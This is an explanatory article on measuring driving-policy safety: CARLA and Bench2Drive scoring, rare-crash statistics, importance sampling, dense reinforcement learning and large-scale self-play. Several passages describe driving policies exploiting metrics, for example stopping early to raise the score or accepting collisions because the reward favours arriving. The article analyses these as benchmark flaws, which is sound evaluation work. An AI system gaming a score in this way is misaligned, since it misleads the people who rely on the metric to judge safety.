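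Stopping early can still raise the score when the danger is concentrated in one place. Suppose a car has driven 9 km of a 10 km route without an infraction and will hit a vehicle in the last kilometre. It scores 90 if it stops. If it finishes, it scores 59 under 2.1 and 81 under the normalised formula with the smaller coefficients. Finishing scores higher than stopping only under the normalised formula with the original coefficients, which gives 95. To exploit this, a car would have to recognise the dangerous stretch in advance, which is much harder than stopping at a fixed distance.

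The new formula also penalizes a severe collision less when the car has already committed many infractions. Under 2.0, hitting a pedestrian halves the score whatever else has happened. Under 2.1, it lowers the score for a completed route from 100 to 50 if there were no other infractions, but only from 12.5 to 11.1 if the car has already hit ten vehicles.

### Success on 150-metre routes

Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark, has 220 routes of about 150 metres, five for each of 44 scenario types. On a route this short, the old formula would reward stopping only if the car had more than about 13 vehicle collisions per kilometre, or two per route. The benchmark reports a driving score and a success rate. According to Zimmerlin and colleagues, a route counts as a success only if its driving score is 100, so the car has to arrive without a penalised infraction.

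Gerstenecker and colleagues point out that the success rate does not reflect the severity of a failure. A car that runs a stop sign and a car that hits a pedestrian both fail, while the 2.0 driving score gives them 80 and 50 if they complete the route. With D for the driving score and S for the success rate in percent, the average score of the failed routes is

(D − S) / (1 − S/100)

The last column of the table uses this formula. SimLingo and HiP-AD drive from cameras, while Think2Drive and PlanT 2.0 get exact information from the simulator. Think2Drive learned by reinforcement learning, and PlanT 2.0 learned by imitating PDM-Lite.

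| System | Driving score | Success rate | Average score when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF++ | 84.2 | 67.3% | 52 |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 67.3% | 54 |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 69.1% | 57 |
| Think2Drive | 91.9 | 85.4% | 44 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 92.4 | 83.8% | 53 |
| PDM-Lite | 97.0 | 92.3% | 61 |

PlanT 2.0 has a higher driving score than Think2Drive but a lower success rate, so Think2Drive loses more points when it fails. The cause could be more pedestrian collisions, several collisions on one route, or stopping before the end of a route, but the two published scores aren't enough to tell which. Both rankings are uncertain. PlanT 2.0's success rate varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and Gerstenecker and colleagues took Think2Drive's scores from another paper because its model is not public.

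Success also varied by kind of scenario, which the overall rate doesn't show. TF++ succeeded in 83% of emergency-braking routes but only 40% of give-way routes. An older system, DriveAdapter, succeeded in 50% of the give-way routes, although its overall rate was only 33%. All the published give-way rates are multiples of ten, which suggests that the category has about ten routes, so DriveAdapter's lead may come from a single route. But TF++'s weakness has a clear cause, since it has no rear camera and can't tell from lidar alone that the vehicle coming up behind it is an ambulance.

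### Higher scores without fewer collisions

Longest6 v2 is a CARLA benchmark with 36 routes of 1.5 to 2 kilometres and simpler traffic than the newer tests. Gerstenecker and colleagues report a driving score of 74.7 for PlanT 2.0, compared with 73 for PDM-Lite and 64 for CaRL, a planner trained with reinforcement learning. Although PlanT 2.0 had the best driving score, it also hit pedestrians most often, at a rate of 0.03, compared with 0.01 for CaRL and 0.00 for PDM-Lite.

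PlanT 2.0 beat CaRL largely because it completed 98.8% of its routes on average, compared with CaRL's 82%. If the collision rates are per kilometre, as is usual on CARLA, PlanT 2.0 has about two pedestrian collisions in one pass through all the routes, and CaRL has fewer than one. These counts are too small to establish which planner is safer around pedestrians, but the driving score doesn't show this uncertainty.

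Route completion is misleading on the long Town13 routes. PlanT 2.0 completed 90.6%, almost as much as PDM-Lite's 92.4%, but its normalised score was 28.6, less than half of PDM-Lite's 61.55. When Gerstenecker and colleagues left Town13 out of its training data, its completion fell only to 83.4%, while its normalised score fell to 13.4.

A 2026 result under the new formula shows how loosely the driving score can follow the number of crashes. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, by Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, added a collision detector called VLAAD to TF++. VLAAD computes a risk score from recent video and passes it to the driving network, so the policy can react to the score directly, which was impossible with Tetteh and Fleming's CLIP scores. One version also uses multiple-instance learning, which trains the detector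 to find the dangerous moments in a clip when only the whole clip is labelled.

Koran and colleagues report that the detector raised the driving score by 14.12% and route completion by 6.62% relative to TF++. The fuller figures in the table come from the page *Autonomous Driving on CARLA Town 13 Leaderboard 2.1 (val)* on Wizwand, a results website. The table's last row matches the reported percentages.

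| System | Distance driven | Collisions per km | Route completion | Driving score (2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF++ | 97.9 km | 1.65 | 39.3% | 4.44 |
| TF++ with further training | 97.1 km | 1.73 | 38.6% | 4.38 |
| VLAAD, basic version | 89.9 km | 1.87 | 36.2% | 4.44 |
| VLAAD with multiple-instance learning | 104.3 km | 1.61 | 41.9% | 5.07 |

The basic version had the same driving score as TF++ but 14% more collisions per kilometre. The better version scored 14% higher than TF++ but had only about 2% fewer collisions per kilometre. It had 7% fewer than the version of TF++ that also had further training, which is the fairer baseline. Because it drove further, it had slightly more collisions in total than the original TF++, about 168 compared with 161. The distances match a single pass through the 20 routes, and another pass could change differences this small.

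The size of an improvement also depends heavily on the benchmark. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) changed PDM-Lite to ignore things its student could not see, such as pedestrians outside the camera's view, and to drive more cautiously where the student would be unsure. With the same amount of training data, the student's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2 but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive.

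The gain was larger on Longest6 v2 than on Bench2Drive partly because penalties accumulate on longer routes. If each 150-metre stretch improved by the same proportion as on Bench2Drive, the gain over 2 km would be about 24%, but the gain on Longest6 v2 was 51%. The two benchmarks also contain different traffic, so route length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Further changes and more training data produced TFv6, which scored 95 on Bench2Drive, 62 on Longest6 v2 and 5 on the Town13 routes. Someone who saw only the Bench2Drive score might think the system was nearly finished. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the car strayed from its route more often, even as infractions in general declined. They had made it less inclined to steer straight for the next point on the route, which reduced collisions but also meant that it no longer snapped back after a mistake.

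### Severe failures in the scores

Systems that collide about every 600 metres, as TF++ did on Town13, are failing in common situations as well as rare ones. A higher driving score is reasonable evidence that such a system has fewer problems overall, if the routes and formula are the same and the difference exceeds the variation between runs. But it is poor evidence about any particular kind of crash. In the dataset that Koran and colleagues built from collisions on the leaderboard's routes, only 55 of 1,521 clips show a pedestrian being hit, while 1,331 show a collision with a vehicle, so a change in pedestrian collisions could easily go unnoticed among the others.

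One crash can also count more than once. Koran and colleagues note that many timeouts and blocked cars follow an earlier collision. But driving away from a crash can raise the score, even though a driver who hits someone on a real road has to stop. Gerstenecker and colleagues saw PlanT 2.0 keep accelerating after collisions, because its training data contained only successful drives. This often caused further impacts, but sometimes the car got free and completed more of its route.

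A success rate is better evidence that a system can handle a known hazard without an infraction. However, Bench2Drive has only five routes per scenario type. A policy that fails one in twenty encounters with a hazard has a 77% chance of passing all five, assuming independent outcomes.

Infractions per kilometre, listed by type, come closest to measuring severe failures, since they count collisions with pedestrians separately from collisions with traffic cones. They can't be turned into crash rates for real roads, because the Town13 routes contain a staged scenario about every 120 metres. They also leave out impact speed, which largely determines whether a pedestrian survives. For pedestrian collisions, researchers should publish the number of collisions, the distance driven and the speed of each impact alongside the driving score.

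## Why rare crashes are hard to learn from and hard to measure

A policy that crashes once in a million drives will almost certainly have no crashes on a benchmark of a few hundred scenes. Such crashes are also hard to prevent, because a policy that learns from experience rarely encounters the situations that lead to them. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) argues that this problem is a root cause of the difficulty of making automated cars safe. It distinguishes the curse of rarity from the better-known curse of dimensionality, in which the number of possible situations grows explosively as a problem gains variables. Deep learning can handle many variables in games such as Go, but a Go program learns something from every game, while most driving contains almost no information about crashes.

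### One useful sample in a million

In each round of training, the program estimates a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters, by averaging over a batch of samples. Suppose that a share ρ of the samples is critical, meaning that it carries information about safety. Liu and Feng compare two estimates based on the same n samples. The ordinary estimate averages the gradients of all the samples. The critical-only estimate replaces the gradient of every normal sample with zero and still divides by n. Their theorem is

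Var(ordinary) ≥ (1/ρ) × Var(critical-only)

It assumes that the gradients of normal samples average zero, so dropping them leaves the expected result unchanged. It also assumes that the squared size of a gradient, X², is independent of whether the sample is critical.

Both estimates have expected value μ. The variance per sample is E[X²] − μ² for the ordinary estimate and ρE[X²] − μ² for the critical-only one, because only critical samples contribute to its first term. Since ρ is at most 1, the second variance is at most ρ times the first.

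Liu and Feng give 10⁻⁶ as an example of ρ. At that value, the ordinary estimate has at least a million times the variance, or a thousand times the standard error. To see why, suppose that every critical sample has a gradient of +1 and every normal sample has +1 or −1 with equal probability. A batch of a million samples contains about one critical sample, which adds 1 to the total. The normal samples together add a random amount, typically around 1,000 in either direction, which hides the critical sample's contribution.

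Dropping the normal samples removes this noise but doesn't make critical samples any more common. For a standard error of 10% of the true gradient, the ordinary estimate in this example needs 10¹⁴ samples. The critical-only estimate needs a millionth as many, but that still means simulating 10⁸ samples to find about 100 critical ones.

### Where the assumptions fail

When ρ is this small, the assumption that normal samples have an average gradient of zero must hold almost exactly. If their average gradient in the example were one-millionth instead, they would contribute as much in total as the critical samples, and dropping them would remove half the gradient.

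The assumption holds exactly if a sample counts as normal only when no available action would change the expected outcome. That is plausible on an empty road if the outcome is a crash within the next second. It is false if the outcome includes progress, because accelerating on an empty road earns reward in MetaDrive and similar simulators. A policy trained only on critical moments would learn little about reaching its destination. A designer could drop normal samples from the safety part of the objective and keep them for the progress part, but this may still discard driving mistakes, such as entering a blind bend too fast, that happen several seconds before anything looks critical.

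The size of the gain depends on the assumption about squared gradients. If critical samples have gradients ten times as large as normal ones, their squares are a hundred times as large, and the gain falls from a million to about ten thousand. If every normal sample has a gradient of exactly zero, there is no noise to remove and no gain. Liu and Feng defend the assumption mainly for the start of training, when a randomly initialised network produces similar noise everywhere. The assumption probably becomes less accurate as the network learns ordinary driving, so a millionfold gain is not a good forecast for a whole training run.

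The critical set also has to include near misses. Suppose that another vehicle cuts in front of a car 100 times. The car brakes 90 times and crashes in 9 of them, and it swerves 10 times and crashes in 5. Braking is safer, with a crash rate of 10% compared with 50%. But the crash records contain only the nine crashes after braking and the five after swerving, so a network trained on them alone to predict crashes would predict one after either action. To learn the difference, it must also be trained on the 86 near misses. Liu and Feng make the same point in terms of the gradient, which has to reflect both the penalty for crashing and the reward for avoiding a crash. They add that much of a crash recording may be uninformative, since the danger often begins only shortly before the impact.

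### Dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a training method that deletes uncritical states from each recorded drive and joins the remaining ones. If a cut-in forces a car to brake and another vehicle hits it 2.8 seconds later, the simulator may have recorded 28 uncritical steps in between. Once those steps are deleted, the learning algorithm can connect the crash directly to the cut-in instead of passing the information back through 28 noisy predictions.

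Feng and colleagues trained the traffic around the automated car to cause crashes, while the car itself did not learn. In their first experiment, a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles on a three-lane highway for 400 metres. Every tenth of a second, it chose either a lane change or one of 31 levels of acceleration for each vehicle. It earned 20 points if the tested car crashed and nothing otherwise. Feng and colleagues trained one network with ordinary PPO on all the data and another with PPO on critical states only.

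The dense version discarded 99.3% of the steps, including every step of 80.5% of the episodes. It learned to cause crashes, while ordinary PPO made no progress. Since only 0.7% of the steps were critical, the theorem predicts that variance falls by a factor of about 140, far less than a million but apparently enough here. The experiment is good evidence that uninformative data can stop a network from learning a rare outcome, but weaker evidence about training a safe driver, who also has to make progress along the road.

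The program has to identify uncritical states before it can discard them. Feng and colleagues did this with a deliberately cautious estimate of the crash risk over roughly the next second. Critical states would be as rare for a learned detector as they are for the policy. Suppose one state in 10,000 is critical, and a detector catches 99% of critical states and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others. It would still raise about ten false alarms for each critical state it caught.

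In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) predict rare critical events in three stages. The first filters out the obviously safe states, the second trains a classifier on the harder ones, and the third adjusts the classifier with dense reinforcement learning on episodes that end in failure. They report fewer missed events and fewer false alarms than earlier methods on data with more than 10,000 normal samples for each critical one. However, they tested the method on a simulated lunar lander and a two-legged walker, whose surroundings are far simpler than those of a car in traffic.

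Liu and Feng also suggest two research directions that don't depend on collecting rare events, but present no results for either. A system might reason about danger from ordinary driving, as people seem to do when they learn to drive in under 100 hours. Or roadside sensors could warn cars about hidden road users, which would make critical situations less common.

### How many crashes a test needs

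Measuring a crash rate runs into a similar problem. Suppose that a car makes n independent test drives and has a probability p of crashing in each. If a crash counts as 1 and any other drive as 0, the variance of one result is p(1 − p), and the variance of the average is p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error of the estimated crash rate:

relative error = √((1 − p) / (np))

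For a small p, this is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of crashes. An estimate based on about 100 crashes has a standard error of 10%, and one based on about four has a standard error of 50%, however many drives it took to collect them. The same formula gives the error of the critical-only gradient in the earlier example, with critical samples in place of crashes.

If no crash occurs, the formula does not help, but the drives still set an upper limit on p. The chance of n drives without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. The crash rate is therefore below about 3/n at 95% confidence.

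A policy that completes a benchmark of 300 scenes without crashing could still crash in 1% of such scenes. At a true rate of 1%, a policy crashes three times per benchmark run on average, the measured crash rate has a relative standard error of about 57%, and there is a 5% chance of seeing no crashes. If one policy crashes three times and another six times, the difference is only about one standard error, which is too small to conclude that the first policy is safer.

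A car that completes all 220 of Bench2Drive's short, staged routes without crashing drives about 33 kilometres. If crashes occurred at random, that result would rule out only rates above about one crash every 11 kilometres. Human drivers in the United States have about one reported crash every 850,000 kilometres. Nobody could infer human-level safety from these routes without knowing how often each hazard occurs on real roads. The calculation also assumes that the test scenes are a random sample of what the car will meet. Repeating the routes with different random seeds gives a better estimate for those routes but adds no new situations.

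### The mileage calculation

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to public roads. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

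A perfect record is the easiest case. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to record 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The table also shows the distances for injuries and crashes, which are much more common. The last row gives the distance a test would need for an 80% chance of detecting that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers.

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
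|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Rate no higher than the human rate, given a perfect record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Small safety improvements are the hardest to detect. If automated cars had only 5% fewer deaths than human drivers, detecting the difference would take 215 billion miles of driving. Large improvements take far fewer miles to detect, so the often-cited requirement of billions of miles does not apply to every safety claim.

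*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two carmaker-related studies, from MobilEye and Volvo, used a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This matters little for RAND's estimate based on 96 deaths, and it doesn't affect the 275 million miles, which come from an exact calculation. It matters more when the car is much safer than a human. If automated cars had 90% fewer deaths, Kalra and Paddock's formula would require only about 70 million miles to show that they were safer. Human drivers would average 0.76 deaths over that distance and would have none almost half the time, so even driving it without a death could not show that the automated cars were better.

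The fleet of 100 cars is also out of date. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. In the same discussion in December 2025, the safety engineer Phil Koopman called the RAND paper dated and said that later work had explored the limits of such calculations. Larger fleets can cover the distance, but developers change the software while the miles accumulate. Fourteen years of driving would combine the records of many policies, and the latest one might account for only a small part of the miles. The human benchmark has also fallen, from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

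Kalra and Paddock conclude that road testing alone cannot establish safety before cars go on sale. They list simulation and accelerated testing among the alternatives, but they expect some uncertainty to remain until the cars are in use.

### Simulating danger more often than it occurs

Importance sampling can reduce the number of simulated drives needed to estimate a crash rate by making rare events more common in the test. Each drive gets a weight equal to its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the test. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of the drives that crashed, divided by the total number of drives.

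Suppose the car ahead brakes very hard in one drive in 10,000, and the tested car crashes in 10% of those drives and never otherwise. The true crash rate is 1 in 100,000. If an engineer makes the car ahead brake very hard in half of 1,000 simulated drives, the tested car crashes about 50 times. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. The estimate's relative error is about 14%. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 5.3 million drives for the same precision.

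The gain depends on knowing which situations are dangerous. Suppose the car also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing when nobody brakes hard, so the true crash rate is about 2 in 100,000. Drives without hard braking make up nearly all real traffic but only half the test, so each has a weight of about 2. A test with 500 of these drives would miss the second kind of crash 99.5% of the time, and its estimate would be about half the true rate. In the other 0.5% of tests, a single crash would add 2/1,000 to the estimate and make it about 100 times too high. The method is still correct on average over many tests, but nearly every individual test would give a figure that is too low, with a small error margin that makes it look reliable.

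Weights are less stable on long drives because the weight of a whole drive is the product of the probability ratios at every step. If altering the traffic raises the average squared weight by 10% per step, the increase over 100 steps is a factor of about 13,800. A million such drives would then estimate a typical average only about as precisely as 70 ordinary ones. The altered traffic has to produce enough additional crashes to make up for this loss of precision.

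### A highway test with modest gains

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tried importance sampling on complete driving systems in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They rebuilt about two kilometres of the I-80 highway in California in a simulator and placed the tested car among five others driven by networks trained to imitate human drivers recorded on that road. The search could change the cars' starting positions, angles and speeds, and 404 parameters of the network that drove the traffic.

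They measured danger by the shortest time to collision during a drive, which is the time until impact if the vehicles keep moving as they are. They searched for dangerous drives with the cross-entropy method. Each round simulated 5,000 drives, picked out the most dangerous 1%, and made the conditions in those drives more likely in the next round, using weights so that unusual conditions were not overcounted. After 100 rounds, the search favored drives in which other vehicles boxed in the tested car and the vehicles behind it drove about 20% faster.

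O'Kelly and colleagues report that the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous drives as ordinary sampling, but the gain in precision was sometimes smaller. For a car that drove mainly by lidar, 100,000 drives from the learned distribution gave an estimate of 19.8 dangerous events per million drives, with a standard error of 8.9. The same number of ordinary drives gave an estimate of 20, with a standard error of 14.1, and 1.3 million ordinary drives gave 12.4, with a standard error of 3.1.

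This comparison leaves out the search, which took another 500,000 drives. With the same total of 600,000 drives, ordinary sampling would have had a standard error of about 4.6 per million, roughly half that of the new method. For a second car that drove from camera images, the search needed only 20,000 drives before a test of 50,000, and at the rarest level of danger the method was more precise even with the search included. Importance sampling is therefore worthwhile only when the search takes few drives compared with the number it saves, for example when engineers can reuse the learned traffic for several versions of a car.

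The estimates also tend to be low. In seven of eight comparisons, importance sampling gave a lower probability of danger than ordinary sampling (using the 1.3 million drives as the reference for the lidar car). In one comparison, importance sampling gave 190 events per million drives and ordinary sampling gave 432. The comparisons overlap, and chance could explain much of the pattern, but we would also expect it if the search had missed some kinds of danger.

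The choice of danger measure affected what the search found. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the tested car, so sideswipes produced lower values than front or rear collisions. Many of the drives rated most dangerous were therefore sideswipes, which may not be the crashes that cause the most harm.

### Traffic that learns when to attack

Feng and colleagues obtained much larger gains by changing less of the traffic. Most of the time, all the surrounding vehicles behave as in ordinary traffic. A network sets only the probability that the most dangerous vehicle nearby makes a hostile manoeuvre, such as a sudden cut-in. Because everything else keeps its natural probability, most of the ratios in the weight are close to 1. They trained the network using dense reinforcement learning, with a reward designed to minimise the variance of the crash estimate rather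 than to cause as many crashes as possible.

The table shows how many drives each method needed for a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%. Ordinary sampling needs about 30 crashes to reach that precision. The last two rows are from tests of a real car.

| Test | Ordinary drives | Accelerated drives | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 |
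| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

Michigan Engineering (2023), the engineering college where much of the team worked, said the result made testing much cheaper. The simulation results support this, although the drive counts exclude the simulations used to train the hostile traffic. The gain was smaller for 25-kilometre trips than for short ones, perhaps because longer drives contain more altered manoeuvres, which make the weights less stable. However, the gain did not fall steadily with distance.

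To check the accelerated estimates, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million ordinary drives on the two-lane highway. The tested car crashed in about 1 in 6 million ordinary drives and about 1 in 300 accelerated ones. After weighting, the two methods agreed on the overall crash rate, the types of crash and the speed difference at impact, within the precision of the test. The overall agreement is convincing, but the ordinary drives contained only about 37 crashes, too few to confirm the rate of any uncommon type.

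Feng and colleagues also found that the network controlling the hostile traffic underestimated the crash rate when it learned only from drives it had generated, because those drives included only crashes that its current behaviour caused. They solved this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy that made hostile manoeuvres 1% of the time. Without the time-consuming ordinary drives for comparison, an engineer might have mistaken the missing crashes for evidence of a safer car.

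On the test tracks, a real Lincoln sedan running the open-source driving system Autoware drove among virtual vehicles, which tested its planning and control on a physical road without endangering anyone. The reported speed-up of more than 100,000 times needs more caution than the simulation results. Feng and colleagues used a simplified model of human driving on the tracks because the full model would have required around 10,000 laps. They calculated the millions of ordinary drives in the comparison rather than carrying them out. The car also received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, so the test could not reveal failures to detect them.

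### An estimate only as good as its traffic

Both projects estimate how often a car would crash in the modelled traffic. In the braking example, if the car ahead brakes hard in two out of 10,000 drives in real traffic but only one in the model, the true crash rate is double the estimate. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about half the true rate.

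The rates of rare manoeuvres have to be estimated from recordings of real traffic, where the manoeuvres are just as rare. If the recordings contain only four cases of very hard braking, the estimated rate has a standard error of about 50%, and that error carries over to every crash estimate that depends on it. Importance sampling removes the need for millions of simulated drives, but it still requires enough real driving data. Liu and Feng point out that predictions that overestimate dangerous behaviour make a car too cautious, while underestimating it leads to unexpected crashes.

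A manoeuvre that the model cannot produce has a probability of zero, and weighting the results cannot correct for its absence. SUMO, the traffic simulator that Feng and colleagues used, came with default drivers designed never to crash. A test with those drivers would have missed every crash that begins with another driver's mistake. Feng and colleagues replaced them with models based on recorded driving in Michigan. Their tests still varied only the road layout and the other vehicles' movements, so the results exclude crashes caused by weather, poor visibility or a fallen tree.

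O'Kelly and colleagues argue that the search remains useful when the traffic model is inaccurate, because it can still find dangerous situations. That seems right, and finding a failure requires a much less accurate model than measuring its frequency. If a car hits a vehicle that cuts in at a realistic speed and distance, engineers can investigate the failure without knowing whether such cut-ins happen once in a thousand drives or once in a million. But they need the frequency to decide which failures to fix first and to claim that the car is safer than a human driver.

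## What remains after 99.8% goal completion: self-play on Waymo scenes

Driving is easy to simulate in large amounts, so one response to the rarity of crashes is to simulate far more of it and let dangerous situations arise on their own. Self-play suits this approach because copies of one policy drive all the vehicles in a scene, so every vehicle supplies experience. Early in training, the policy drives badly and creates emergencies that seldom occur in recorded traffic. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained such a policy on scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. After a day of training on a single graphics processor, 99.8% of its vehicles reached their goals in scenes not used in training. They built the policy to control the other road users in simulated tests of automated cars, not to drive a real one.

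### One policy for every vehicle

Each scene lasts nine seconds, and the policy controls up to 64 vehicles. Each vehicle starts where the recorded one started, and its goal is where the recorded one ended up. The policy chooses one of 91 combinations of acceleration and steering for each vehicle ten times a second. It observes the road and other vehicles within 50 metres, but not the other vehicles' goals, and it has no memory. Cornelisse and colleagues left out pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights.

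A vehicle earns 1 point for coming within two metres of its goal and loses 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. The penalty is fixed and there is no cost budget, so it doesn't increase if the vehicles keep crashing. A collision does not end the drive, but a vehicle disappears once it reaches its goal.

These rules can make a collision worthwhile. A vehicle that bumps another once and then arrives earns 0.25 points, more than the zero it would earn by waiting safely until time runs out. Training also discounts future reward by 1% per step, so arriving three seconds later reduces the goal's value by about 26%. By that arithmetic, a vehicle should accept up to about a 35% risk of a single collision to save three seconds. Vehicles may also learn to stay still if random early driving brings mostly penalties, and Cornelisse and colleagues recommend enough exploration to prevent this.

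The day of training produced about two billion steps of experience, although the paper also gives the figure as one billion. On average across 10,000 unseen scenes, 99.81% of vehicles reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. The figures on training scenes were almost the same, at 99.84%, 0.38% and 0.26%. Policies trained on 10,000 or more scenes showed no significant gap in performance between training and test scenes, which is good evidence that they had learned to drive in this kind of scene and not just memorised examples.

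Cornelisse and colleagues compare these results with two leading imitation models, whose vehicles collided in 5–6% of scenes and left the road in 6–12%. They claim at least a 15-fold improvement, but the figures they cite give an 11- to 14-fold improvement for collisions alone.

### Why 9% of scenes still contain a failure

Cornelisse and colleagues count a scene as solved only if every vehicle arrives without colliding or leaving the road. About 9% of the test scenes fell short of this. (The paper gives the number as 896 in one place and 862 in another.)

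The percentages are compatible because a scene holds many vehicles. Suppose that 100 scenes contain ten vehicles each and that nine vehicles fail, all in different scenes. Then 0.9% of the vehicles have failed, but 9% of the scenes contain a failure. The real results are similar. In addition to the vehicles that collided or left the road, 0.14% missed their goals without doing either, which brings the total to about 0.9%. In an unsolved scene, therefore, about one vehicle in ten failed on average. A passenger in one of these vehicles would care about the lower figure, but an engineer using the scene to test another car would care more about the higher one, since any unintended crash could spoil the test.

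The goal rate also includes many vehicles that start beside their goals and only have to stay there. Excluding vehicles that need to travel less than two metres lowers the rate to 99.40% and more than triples the share that miss their goals. Of the remaining vehicles, 0.5% collide and 0.6% leave the road.

A high goal rate is also a poor guide to collisions here. In the main test, 0.19% of vehicles missed their goals, and 0.14% missed them without colliding or leaving the road. So only about 0.05% missed their goals and also collided or left the road. Since 0.44% of vehicles collided, nearly nine in ten of those must still have reached their goals.

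### Crowded roads, odd layouts and distant goals

Cornelisse and colleagues examined the worst 0.5% of test scenes for each kind of failure. Roundabouts made up 15% of the scenes with the highest collision rates. Tight corners, narrow lane entries and parking lots also caused trouble, especially for large vehicles. Other collisions happened at intersections, on fast highways and in crowds, where one vehicle had to yield to another.

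In a third group, the vehicles were running out of time. Their goals were further away than most, and they tried to squeeze past other vehicles or through narrow lanes before the nine seconds were up. The reward encourages this. A longer time limit might remove some of these collisions without any improvement in driving skill.

Some goals might also be impossible to reach. Cornelisse and colleagues assume that none are, because a human driver reached each one in the recording. However, the human drove among the recorded vehicles, and in self-play another vehicle may block the way. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) checked part of this assumption by converting recorded human drives into actions and running them through a newer simulator. All the drives completed their routes, which suggests that few goals are impossible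 when no other vehicle blocks the way. But the simulator registered 0.8% of the drives as leaving the road, even when the simulated path matched the recording almost exactly.

Recordings can produce false collisions too. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) lists a collision rate of 0.61% for human drives replayed in Waymax. The human drivers probably hit nothing in most of the scenes counted as collisions. A vehicle's recorded outline can be slightly too large or in the wrong place, and if two outlines overlap at the start, no policy can avoid the collision. Some of the 0.44% may therefore come from errors in the data, but Cornelisse and colleagues do not say how much.

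Unusual goals were much harder than unusual roads. In the training data, only 0.73% of vehicles made a U-turn and 1.13% drove in reverse, mostly to leave a parking space. When Cornelisse and colleagues placed goals behind the vehicles in 13 scenes, the goal rate fell from 100% to 53.5%, and 10% of the vehicles collided. Fifteen minutes of further training on those scenes brought the goal rate back to 100%. This shows that the policy can learn such manoeuvres quickly from examples, but not that it can handle rare situations missing from its training.

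### One collision every 17 kilometres

A collision rate of 0.44% means a vehicle collides once in about 227 scenes. At nine seconds per scene, that is one collision every 34 minutes of driving, or every 17 km at an assumed average speed of 30 km/h. Cornelisse and colleagues estimate about one crash every 30 minutes and say this is well below human ability.

For human drivers, the paper cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and up to one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco, distances about 47,000 and 1,500 times as long as 17 km. These ratios are not literal comparisons, because the figures count different things.

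Police records miss many minor collisions, while the simulator counts any contact between two vehicle outlines. It also counts a collision between two moving vehicles twice, once for each vehicle. Counting each crash once could make the interval up to twice as long, or 34 km. Both differences make the policy look worse than it is. The San Francisco figure comes from ride-hail drivers in a dense city, so it is probably the closer match for Waymo's urban scenes, but it covers whole trips rather than selected nine-second clips.

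Other differences favour the policy. Many of the vehicles barely move, and the rest disappear when they reach their goals, so the average vehicle drives for less than nine seconds per scene. The policy also receives exact positions, has no pedestrians or cyclists to avoid, and shares the road only with copies of itself. Correcting for these differences would change the ratios a lot, but probably not enough to bring the policy close to a human driver.

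### GigaFlow and 1.6 billion kilometres

A much larger experiment gives stronger evidence that scale helps. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called GigaFlow and trained a policy over 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. Training took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The same network controlled every road user in each simulated world, with up to 150 at a time, including cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians.

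The program gave each road user its own random reward weights so that they would behave differently. Some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. A vehicle could not observe the others' weights, so it had to learn to cope with unpredictable neighbours. Training also discarded the samples from which the policy had least to learn, up to 80% of the total. Feng and colleagues' removal of uncritical states is a similar idea.

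The policy learned some skills only after a great deal of driving. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes to merge into one. Vehicles from the left lane still did not merge reliably after 10 billion training steps, but all of them did after 100 billion. In a harder test, three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights, and the policy became reliable only after a trillion steps. These results support the idea that more experience removes failures, at least in difficult situations that self-play can generate.

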